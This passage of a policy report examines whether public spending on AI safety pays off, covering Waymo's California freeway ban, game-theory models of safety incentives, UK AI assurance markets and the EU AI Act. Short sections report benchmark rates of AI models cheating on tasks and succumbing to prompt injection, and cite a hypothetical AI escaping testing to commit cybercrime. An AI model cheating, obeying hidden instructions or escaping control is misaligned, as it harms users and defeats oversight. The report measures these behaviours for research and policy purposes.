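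More reliable AI would still help these employees even if they never noticed the improvement. An accountant who doesn't check an AI system's figures will make fewer errors if the system makes fewer. Safety research can therefore raise productivity without making anyone trust AI more, which is a stronger argument for it than the one about adoption.

### Permission to operate

Some AI products also need permission from a regulator, which can withdraw it suddenly. Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, lost its permission this way in November 2026.

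Waymo calculates that its driverless cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that Waymo used police reports and mileage to estimate how often people crash in the areas where its cars drive, and applied a 32 per cent correction because drivers don't report every minor accident. Waymo concluded that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes, which, combined with the 82 per cent figure, implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025.

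The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers, independently reached a similar result. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the institute compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human ones in the same places and years. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, which were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo crashed 4 per cent more often.

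Despite all this, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 5 November, three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101. The next day, another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

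Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, points out that California imposed the ban despite the company's safety record. But Waymo's 82 per cent figure covers only city streets, so it is not evidence about freeways, and a low average crash rate does not rule out a dangerous fault in one situation. Waymo had already suspended freeway rides in May over construction zones and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) quotes the regulator's complaint that the problem came back after Waymo took corrective action.

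A larger fleet makes such trouble more likely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, but accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. A company that triples its mileage has to cut its crash rate by two-thirds to keep the number of crashes the same.

The ban is the closest thing here to a natural experiment. Waymo's freeway rides stopped in California, and the company itself suspended them in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Riders' trust played no part in these stoppages. Rides on city streets continued, but according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), losing freeways could change routes, journey times and the cost of a ride compared with Uber or Lyft.

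So a safety failure can halt adoption, but public spending might not have prevented this one, since Waymo knew about the fault and had tried to fix it. A state could pay for a test course with realistic roadworks and require cars to pass a test there before they carry passengers on freeways. That might have delayed the launch of Waymo's freeway service, but it could also have given the regulator evidence, before the cars went back on the road in July, that the repair hadn't worked.

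### Do buyers pay for safety?

If customers will pay more for safer AI, developers have an incentive to provide it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to work out how strong that incentive is.

In the model, one AI provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build it into their products. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves them money but occasionally gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency, not the provider, then loses customers or pays a penalty.

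Events happen in a fixed order. The provider decides how much safety training to do, and then bargains with each firm over the fee for access. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, using its own data, and finally chooses how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* sets how much imperfect training adds to it. The firm has *k* safety examples of its own, and the provider has *n*. The exponent *β* sets how quickly accidents fall as training data grows. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, accounts for the provider's general examples fitting the firm's work less well than the firm's own examples do. If *ρ* is 0.5, for instance, 10,000 of the provider's examples help a travel agency as much as 100 of its own.

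The provider bears none of the accident costs, but it can charge a higher fee for a safer model because the model saves each firm money. The size of the increase depends on the provider's bargaining power. Because the firms keep the rest of the saving, the provider may do less safety training than would be best for the industry as a whole.

The shortfall can be large. Suppose the provider charges a flat subscription, has half the bargaining power, and serves firms that also do some training of their own. If *ρ* is 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider will use only a quarter of the safety examples that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates with the provider separately.

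Competition gives travel agencies a reason to spend more on safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so each one spends more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. But competition also shrinks profits, which gives each agency less reason to invest in safety. Total safety can therefore go up or down as a market becomes more competitive.

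Tsoy also works out what various policies would do.

| Policy | Effect on safety | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that hold the provider to a minimum | Provider trains more; total safety never falls | Very strict audits may drive the provider out |
| Minimum standard for the firms' products | Rises if the standard is above what firms already do | Firms may give up AI if the standard is too strict |
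| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits, which may slow adoption |
| Subsidy for the firms' training | Rises if firms do training of their own | Costs public money |
| Subsidy for the provider's training | Rises if firms do no training of their own | Costs public money |

The last row shows that if firms already do their own safety training, a modest government subsidy to the provider leaves the finished products no safer. Each firm cuts its own training by enough to offset the provider's extra work, so the subsidy only saves the firms some money.

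In the model, the provider's training helps every customer, including foreign ones, while a firm's training helps only that firm. A country without a leading AI developer would therefore probably gain more relative advantage by helping its own banks and hospitals make AI safe for their work.

Tsoy tests none of this against data. The model has a single provider, while real firms can switch between several. It also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI system less useful, so it leaves out part of the safety tax. It covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

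### Frequent faults and rare disasters

That omission matters because markets treat the two very differently. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sorts accidents by who gets hurt and how often they happen. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

Many small, frequent accidents, such as bad advice from a chatbot, harm a company's own customers. Customers can complain, demand a lower price or go elsewhere, so the company has good reason to fix the fault even without much pressure from the courts. People who never bought the product can't put this commercial pressure on the developer. They include the victims in one of Trout's examples, where an AI system escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes.

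Victims could sue, but a company can lose only what it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $1 million. If it cares only about money, it will refuse to spend $2 million a year on a precaution that would remove the whole risk. If the developer instead caused 1,000 accidents a year that cost $10,000 each, it could afford to compensate every victim, so it would have a reason to spend up to $10 million a year preventing the accidents.

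Fierce competition can further weaken the incentive to invest in safety. Safety research costs much the same whether a company has a million customers or a hundred million, so companies that split a market each have fewer sales over which to spread the cost. Rivals can also copy the results. And if a better product brings in more money than a safer one, a company racing for customers will assign its researchers to improving the product rather than making it safer. Trout admits that the evidence is mixed. One study found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

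Insurance could correct some of this. If the law made the developer in the example buy full cover, an insurer that understood the risk would charge about $100 million a year, and the $2 million precaution would look cheap by comparison. Trout cites research in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes for environmental damage. Trout proposes compulsory cover against AI catastrophes, ideally from a specialised insurer that the leading developers own jointly. Such an insurer could also pay for research that no single developer would fund.

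AI catastrophes would be difficult to insure against because nobody has a good record of them from which to set a price. But the argument about incentives does not depend on insurance. Buyers push companies to fix the faults that affect buyers, which are mostly not the faults that could do the most harm.

### What buyers can now compare

Until recently, buyers had little besides developers' own reports for judging a model's safety. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 tests of AI agents. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter said he hoped for a "race to the top" on safety, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

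Models differed widely in the test of cheating. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan considers even small rates a problem because agents have chances to cheat many times a day.

A buyer would still have trouble choosing, because the safest model depends on which risk concerns them most. Two other Google models did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for an open model from Nvidia.

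Testers also disagree about cheating. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | no figure reported |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% (version not given) |
| Gemini | 62.8% (3.8 Flash) | 75% (version not given) |

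CheatBench and Gray Swan both find that Grok and Gemini models cheat a lot, but they differ on which models are most honest. CheatBench ranks Opus 5.5 first, with Muse Spark 1.3 second at 39 per cent, while Gray Swan places four OpenAI models ahead of Opus 5.5. The tests use different tasks and may have covered different versions of the models, and a purchasing manager would probably struggle to account for these differences.

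There is no good evidence yet that buyers follow these rankings. Gray Swan's tracker is only days old, and neither test comes with sales figures. IT Brew asks whether businesses should consider cheating when they choose a model, but does not show that any have. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating. Buyers may prefer such instructions to paying for a more honest model.

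People's choices suggest that convenience and price often matter more to them than safety. In January 2026, many people gave OpenClaw, a free agent that manages email and calendars, full access to their computers. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that within days researchers found critical security holes in OpenClaw and more than 230 malicious add-ons in its official registry.

Offices show the same pattern. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 70 per cent of employees who used AI did so through free public tools, and 42 per cent through tools their employer provided. Nearly half had put company information into public tools. Where the employer had banned generative AI, 67 per cent admitted to such behaviour, although some firms may have imposed the ban in response to it.

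Large corporate customers may still care about safety, since they have lawyers and more to lose than someone trying out a free agent. But the claim that safer AI sells better lacks the most basic evidence, a record of customers switching to a safer model or paying more for one.

### Would companies do it anyway?

If buyers start to reward safety, public money becomes more likely to replace private spending than to add to it. Tsoy's model supports this objection because, in the model, firms that lose money through accidents invest in preventing them. Private groups are also paying for some of the work of measuring safety. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself, and car insurers paid for the independent check on Waymo.

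One reply is that buyers can reward safety only when they can see it, and no single buyer has much reason to pay for tests that everyone can use. A public laboratory could run the same tests on every model and publish the results, as NIST does for facial recognition. This would be most useful where private testers disagree, as they do about cheating.

But closing some of the gaps takes rules more than money. The insurers' researchers could calculate Waymo's crash rate only because the company chooses to disclose its driverless mileage. Other robotaxi companies don't have to disclose comparable figures, so buyers and regulators can't tell whether their cars are safer than human drivers. A law requiring disclosure would cost the state very little.

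The risk of rare disasters is a better reason for public spending, because customers will not pay to protect strangers. Here too, the state could require developers to buy insurance and leave insurers to pay for some of the safety research. But the state would probably still have to fund research that would not reduce insurance claims within a few years.

This is a problem for the argument about adoption, because customers care most about everyday faults, which companies already have reason to fix. Public money adds most when it goes toward preventing disasters, which few customers think about when they choose a product. It may therefore help adoption mainly by preventing an accident so bad that regulators shut down a whole industry, as California shut down one company's freeway service.

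## Testing and certification as an export industry

Even if safer AI does little to speed up adoption, a country could earn money by testing AI for customers abroad. A British firm, for example, could charge a Canadian hospital to check a model. Britain is the obvious case to study because its government paid economists to measure the AI testing industry and then published forecasts of its growth. Advisers to the UK government had earlier pointed to cyber security as an example to follow. That industry employed 43,000 people full-time and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy in 2019.

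### What the firms sell

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) divides the industry's products into advice and training, such as helping a bank decide who must approve a model before staff use it, and technical tools that test the AI system itself. Large providers tend to audit a system from design to use, while small ones more often review how a client manages its AI. The specialist firms' main customers are in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where companies already pay for other kinds of checks.

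Public money supplies this trade with tests, tools and people. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) describes how the police asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and how NPL hired a private company. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has released Bailo, free software for keeping records of AI models and reviewing them before use. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave more than £500,000 to four teams that developed ways to audit AI for bias.

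Staff carry knowledge out of government too. According to techUK's *One year on*, David Sully worked for the government on defence and security for over a decade before he co-founded Advai. The company sells red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Free tools such as Bailo are poorly suited to supporting exporters, because foreign competitors can download them as easily as British firms can. The experience of the people who built Bailo is harder to copy, though a competitor abroad can gain some of it by hiring one of them.

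### Counting the industry

The consultancy Frontier Economics counted 524 firms that supply AI assurance in the UK. Together they employed an estimated 12,572 people and contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus what they spend on supplies.

Assurance is the core business of only 84 of these firms. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms, and 33 adopt AI and do assurance in-house. The specialists contributed £0.36 billion, so nearly two-thirds of the value comes from firms that mainly do something else. The total therefore depends heavily on how much of a developer's or consultancy's work Frontier treated as assurance.

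The minister's foreword to DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the figure of 524, but the introduction cites the same 2024 analysis for a count of 161 UK-based assurance firms. DSIT does not explain the difference. The smaller figure may exclude foreign-owned firms, or developers that mostly check their own products. DSIT acknowledges that third-party firms, which check other companies' AI, make up a fairly small part of the market.

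The data are also older than they appear. Contracts Finder (2023) lists a £159,725 contract with Frontier, apparently for this study, that ended in March 2024. Differences in how firms were counted could explain part of the rise from 17 specialist firms in a 2023 government study to 84 in Frontier's, which DSIT interprets as rapid growth.

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* also found that Britain does more AI assurance relative to the size of its economy than comparable countries, which DSIT names as the United States, Germany and France. This is a reasonable sign of a head start, but it doesn't mean Britain has the largest industry, since the American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's.

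### Two forecasts for 2035

Frontier expects the industry to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, that takes growth of 18.5 per cent a year:

(6.53 / 1.01)<sup>1/11</sup> − 1 = 0.185

In the 2025 roadmap, DSIT instead uses a figure of £18.8 billion, which would require growth of 30.5 per cent a year. The industry would double in size about every four years on Frontier's forecast and about every two and a half years on DSIT's.

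Frontier presents its figure as what could happen even if many obstacles remain. But new industries often grow fast because they start from almost nothing, and few keep growing that fast for another 11 years. At half Frontier's growth rate, the industry would reach only about £2.7 billion.

DSIT's larger figure depends on removing barriers to AI adoption in general, and the roadmap gives no calculation for it. The forecast assumes that adoption speeds up, so it can't be evidence that assurance will speed it up, as ministers hope. Some of the growth might come from policies unrelated to testing, such as making computing cheaper.

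Forecasts for the world market are even rougher. The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, puts it at $276 billion by 2030, using a broad definition that includes AI security and alignment. DSIT's 2024 report cites an estimate of $184 billion for the entire global AI industry in 2024. The industry has grown greatly since then, so the forecast is not impossible, but it is a poor basis for a national budget.

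### What holds the market back

Frontier explains the gap between actual and possible sales with four problems from economic theory. Buyers can't easily judge a test's quality, and developers know more about their models than testers do (information asymmetries). Some of the benefit of a good test goes to people who didn't pay for it (positive externalities). Firms hesitate because nobody knows how AI and its rules will develop (market uncertainty), or because each is waiting for others to agree on common methods (coordination failure). Frontier estimates that possible demand exceeds current sales by £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion, so anywhere from half to five-sixths of possible demand could be unmet.

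DSIT's roadmap has a more practical list of four barriers, with a government response to each.

| Barrier | The problem | Government response | Progress by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Buyers can't tell good assurance from bad | A consortium to build a profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics | Code in preparation |
| Skills | Few people combine the technical, legal and other knowledge needed | A framework of skills and competencies | Framework in preparation |
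| Information access | Clients withhold data about their systems | A guide to what testers need to see | Guide in preparation |
| Innovation | Weak incentives to invest and few places for joint research | An £11 million innovation fund | Centre for AI Measurement opened |

The consortium began work in June 2026 for an initial year. Its members include BCS, the professional body for computing; NPL; the British Standards Institution; and UKAS, the national accreditation service, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. By September, a year after the roadmap, techUK said the industry still lacked an agreed skills framework and a professional body to uphold standards.

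DSIT said that firms could apply for the first round of the £11 million innovation fund in spring 2026. In January, however, it signed a four-year contract with NPL, worth £10.5 million before tax, to run a Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) records that the department awarded the contract without competition because it saw no reasonable alternative supplier. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reports that the centre is part of the fund, which would leave about £500,000 for other recipients. In September, techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

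Giving the money to a measurement institute is defensible because rival testers need common methods, which no single firm has much reason to fund. NPL also expects the centre to give Britain "a distinct competitive advantage". The contract's targets include at least three research outputs a year and three joint projects or industry events, but NPL could meet them without any British firm winning a customer abroad.

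NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* gave 10 November 2026 as the planned date of the launch event. According to techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, NPL has since launched the centre, but it is too early to judge its effect on sales.

Singapore has started by finding customers for testing firms. In February 2025 its AI Verify Foundation launched a Global AI Assurance Pilot, which pairs these firms with organisations that use generative AI. DSIT's roadmap describes the aim as turning emerging testing practices into common norms. The pairing also addresses the problem of information access, because the testers get a working system to examine. They can then show future customers that they have tested a real product, which gives them an advantage over British firms waiting for a skills framework. The design is promising, but DSIT gives no sales or export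 figures for the pilot, so its commercial results are unknown.

### How much the country would gain

A testing firm's value added does not measure the national gain from its work. When a British bank pays a British firm £1 million for a test, the firm's income is the bank's cost, so the country is better off only if the test prevents errors or lets the bank use AI sooner. Ranking tests by value added alone could put an expensive test that is useless above a good one that is cheap.

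Exports avoid this problem because a foreign customer pays. Yet neither DSIT's 2024 report nor its roadmap shows how much of the £1.01 billion comes from abroad, which is the most important figure for the export argument. The testers could also have done other skilled work. If that work would have produced 90 per cent as much value, only a tenth of the value added from exports is a gain to the country.

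Even on that assumption, the Centre for AI Measurement could pay for itself fairly easily. To cover its £10.5 million cost, it would need to generate about £105 million in extra export value added. Over four years, that is about £26 million a year, or 2.6 per cent of the industry's present size. The investment therefore looks sensible, but one this small is unlikely to give the country a large advantage.

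The assurance industry is small compared with the rest of British AI. National Technology News' *UK government launches AI assurance roadmap* puts the AI sector's economic contribution at £11.8 billion, nearly 12 times Frontier's figure for assurance. British AI companies raised £2.9 billion from private investors in a year, more than 260 times the size of the innovation fund. The government's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to back British AI firms.

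Assurance looks larger when measured by jobs. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* counts 86,139 people in AI-related work, so assurance would employ about one in seven of them. However, that study and Frontier's define their industries differently, and many of Frontier's assurance firms also develop AI.

techUK says that AI could add £550 billion to the economy by 2035. Frontier's forecast for the whole assurance industry is about 1.2 per cent of that amount, and DSIT's is 3.4 per cent. Assurance that made AI only slightly more useful across the economy could therefore be worth more than all the fees that testers earn. That would be a return on better or faster adoption, for which the evidence is weak.

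### Would anyone buy it without a law?

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* names regulation, legal liability and market expectations as the sources of demand for independent assurance, and concludes that organisations still use too little of it. Of these sources, only regulation strictly needs a new law. Companies may also pay for a test because they fear a lawsuit or because an important customer asks for one.

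There are signs of such voluntary demand. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors ask for assurance evidence before they invest, insurers consider it when they decide on cover, and purchasing teams are starting to write it into contracts. techUK is a trade body representing companies that sell assurance, and it gives no figures for how often any of this happens. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, is more cautious. It thinks reputation and customer trust "may" persuade companies to adopt assurance voluntarily, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*.

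Many potential customers don't know about the products that need the most AI expertise, so they are less likely to ask for them than for more familiar ones. DSIT's 2024 report draws on a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Nearly all were familiar with risk assessments (98 per cent) and performance testing (94 per cent), which other industries have used for decades. Far fewer knew of red teaming (35 per cent) or model cards (37 per cent), which are standard summaries of what a model does and where it fails.

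Foreign laws already create some of the demand for testing. DSIT cites a study by British regulators suggesting that more UK buyers now look to the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits when they seek assurance. This helps British testers who learn those rules, but it also makes their sales depend partly on foreign legislators, who can delay a requirement or reserve the work for approved local bodies.

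### Work that never reaches the market

Developers are both major buyers of assurance and the largest group of suppliers. Developers and in-house adopters together make up 258 of Frontier's 524 firms, or just under half. Some developers may sell tests to others, but a developer that checks only its own model has no service to export.

Developers have a practical advantage over outside testers, who often can't see a model's training data or inner workings. This matters more for exporters, since many of the most capable models belong to American companies that have no obligation to give a British testing firm access. One possible remedy is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where outsiders can evaluate a model without taking away confidential information. The AI Security Institute has piloted one with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

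Defence and security show how public buyers come to do assurance in-house. Karner and colleagues interviewed officials and suppliers in 15 sessions between August and October 2025. Intelligence agencies had built their own assurance teams when there was almost no outside market, and they still buy only specialised tools. The armed forces and police rely more on outsiders because they lack the skills. But secrecy limits which firms can bid, and suppliers complain of short contracts that may end after a pilot. On some projects, a small company also can't keep the rights to a tool it develops, which would stop it from selling that tool abroad. The interviews explain why a large public buyer may create few exporters, though 15 sessions can't show how much work stays in-house across the economy.

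### Can buyers trust the tests?

DSIT acknowledges in the roadmap that the quality of the assurance on sale is unclear and that the technical standards for judging it are unfinished. None of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance is issued by a UKAS-accredited organisation. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum review which found that 38 per cent of AI governance tools mentioned, recommended or used measures that could cause harm. The review was not limited to British products, but a country that hopes to sell trusted assurance has particular reason to worry about bad tests.

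DSIT considered three remedies: certifying individual testers, certifying their methods, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to begin with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. Certifying methods can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many firms opt out because of the cost.

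That order makes sense for a young profession but is less helpful to exporters. DSIT says certified methods and accredited firms could open foreign markets because both rest on global technical standards, but it doesn't say the same of a British professional qualification. UKAS has begun a pilot to accredit bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This certificate shows that a company has an orderly system for managing its AI, but a foreign hospital that wants to know whether a particular model works will still need a test that its own regulator accepts.

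## Rules, standards and access to markets

A country gains more from a safety test if foreign regulators adopt it. The country's firms will have spent years building products to pass that test, while their competitors have to catch up. Governments can pursue this by paying for the measurement science behind technical standards, or by passing a strict law and counting on the size of their market to spread it. Most of the evidence concerns laws, although both supporters and critics of research funding use it.

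### From a laboratory to a law

For example, a public laboratory might work out how to measure how often AI agents obey an attacker's hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. It could turn the measurement into a test with a pass mark and take the draft to a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national delegations negotiate the text. If a legislature or purchasing department then required products to meet the standard, firms in the laboratory's country would already know the test, so they would spend less on adapting their products to sell abroad.

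The EU's AI Act sets general requirements, such as accuracy and robustness, and European standards bodies write the technical detail. Regulators presume that a company following those standards meets the requirements they cover.

Any of these steps can fail. The laboratory may not find a measure that experts accept. Gray Swan and the Center for AI Safety already rank models differently on cheating, and a pass mark requires an agreed measure. A government may also withhold the results, as the US administration did when it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and other countries can't adopt a test they haven't seen.

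Rival states also send delegations to standards committees. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) noted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that the EU had long influenced ISO's product standards, but that China and the United States were becoming more active on AI. Taking part is fairly cheap. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $10.2 million a year to share its findings, shape international standards and work with industry, less than half what it needs to develop the tests. On a minimal budget, CAISI could spare only a small team for standards bodies.

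A standards committee may agree on a standard that no legislature ever adopts. If a legislature does adopt it, domestic firms gain only a temporary advantage. Suppose a British company spends £5 million adapting its product in 2026 and a Canadian competitor spends the same in 2028. For two years, only the British company can supply customers who insist on the standard. After that, it keeps whatever customers and experience it gained, but its costs are no lower than its competitor's.

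A government can also use its experts to resist other countries' rules, so the same technical staff may help write a standard in one committee and block one in another. When the US administration renamed its AI safety institute CAISI, it tasked the centre with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

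### Bradford's five conditions

A large market can sometimes spread its rules abroad without any committee. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU does this without other countries' cooperation. The effect is called de facto when companies choose to follow EU rules outside Europe, and de jure when foreign governments adopt similar rules. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, sets out five conditions, all of which a jurisdiction must meet to have this effect. AI fits some of these conditions better than others.

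The jurisdiction needs a consumer market so large that companies would lose too much by leaving, and the EU has one. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that the EU and the United States together account for more than half of spending on AI. But some developers have stayed out. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU its Llama models that handle images as well as text, blaming unpredictable regulation. Leaving is easier for a company that gives a model away than for one that earns a lot from European customers.

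A state also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and institutions to write and enforce good rules. This has been a weak point for the EU in AI. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers postponed part of the Act because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. The EU has since given its AI Office more power. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists inspections, compulsory requests for information, and penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover while a company continues to break the rules.

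A state's rules change what companies do only if they are stricter than the rules elsewhere. The EU's AI Act is strict across a wide range of uses, but not all. By 2022, China had regulated the algorithms that recommend videos and posts, earlier and more strictly than the EU.

Bradford's fourth condition is that the rules apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, rather than capital, which investors can take elsewhere. A bank in Lyon that uses AI to judge loan applications has to obey EU law wherever the AI's developer is based, but the developer can still choose to hire and build in California. The EU therefore has more control over how Europeans use AI than over where companies develop it.

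Finally, companies must find it better to follow one set of rules everywhere than to make a separate product for each market. Bradford says this is the most important condition in her theory. Sometimes the law leaves no choice, as with a global merger, which companies can't complete in one country and abandon in another. In other cases, separate products are technically difficult or too expensive to make.

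The economic choice comes down to a simple comparison. Let *D* be the yearly cost of maintaining a separate European version, *R* the company's sales outside Europe, and *s* the share of those sales it would lose in profit by selling the European version there too. The company sells one version worldwide if

*D* > *sR*

If a company sells $3 billion of AI a year outside Europe, a separate version for those markets might cost it $50 million a year. It will then sell the European version everywhere if doing so costs less than that $50 million, or about 1.7 per cent of its sales outside Europe.

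Whether AI companies apply one market's rules elsewhere depends on the requirement. Requirements for better training data or a more robust design affect a model early in its development, and maintaining two models from then on is expensive. But a company can show only its European users a notice that they are talking to a chatbot at almost no cost. The requirements that depend most on safety research are therefore the most likely to spread.

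But it isn't clear how much Europe gains when companies adapt their products to its rules. Most of the large companies that would do so are American. European firms benefit mainly because their competitors face the same costs, which removes a disadvantage but doesn't give them an advantage. In response to the charge of protectionism, Bradford says that when the EU has taken competition cases against American technology companies, the winners have mostly been other American companies. If so, the rules aren't protectionist, but they also haven't helped European firms much.

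### What happened to the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast, based on the Commission's draft of April 2021, in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. They tentatively expected both kinds of Brussels effect for parts of the law. The draft placed its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" uses, an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. They thought companies were most likely to apply the rules worldwide for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, and some legal software, and less likely to do so for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They also thought companies might do the same for the models on which developers build other products.

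The Act became law in 2024. The European Commission writes in *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, that the Act "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. The timetable is now as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation |
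| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a summary of training content |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers; duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks on the output of older generative systems |
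| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

It is too early to judge the main forecast, because the EU has postponed the rules it depended on. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another extension. High-risk systems already on sale when the rules take effect are generally exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, so some developers have a reason to release products early.

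The evidence so far on companies' behaviour is mixed. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American firms responded to EU digital rules by changing only their European services. But it also describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of corporate AI use that suggests the Brussels Effect may not be over. The article appeared in June 2026, before most of the Act's high-risk requirements had taken effect.

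The EU and its critics disagree about why it postponed its rules for high-risk AI. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, who said the aim was to have standards and guidelines ready first and that the delay was "not about backing down from the rules". World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* argues that readiness was not the only reason, citing a Reuters report that the Commission proposed the delay after resistance from large technology companies. Both accounts are probably right. The standards were late, which gave opponents of the rules a respectable reason to ask for more time.

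Few of the law's critics are satisfied with the result. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU over-regulates high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* argues almost the opposite, that Europe risks losing rules that influenced the world without fixing what holds its technology companies back.

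### Pressure from Washington

Bradford wrote in 2021 that the stricter regulator prevails when two equal powers disagree. Her argument assumes that companies respond to the rules without their governments intervening, but the US government has intervened.

In late 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that the proposed Omnibus did not go far enough. According to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*, he said relief from American steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further digital reforms. In July 2026, the month the Omnibus took effect, the EU fined Google €890 million over its app store and search engine. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reports that President Trump responded by announcing an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs against practices the government finds unfair. In November,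 the US trade representative's office was preparing investigations into digital rules in the EU, South Korea and Australia, according to a Politico report described in SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*.

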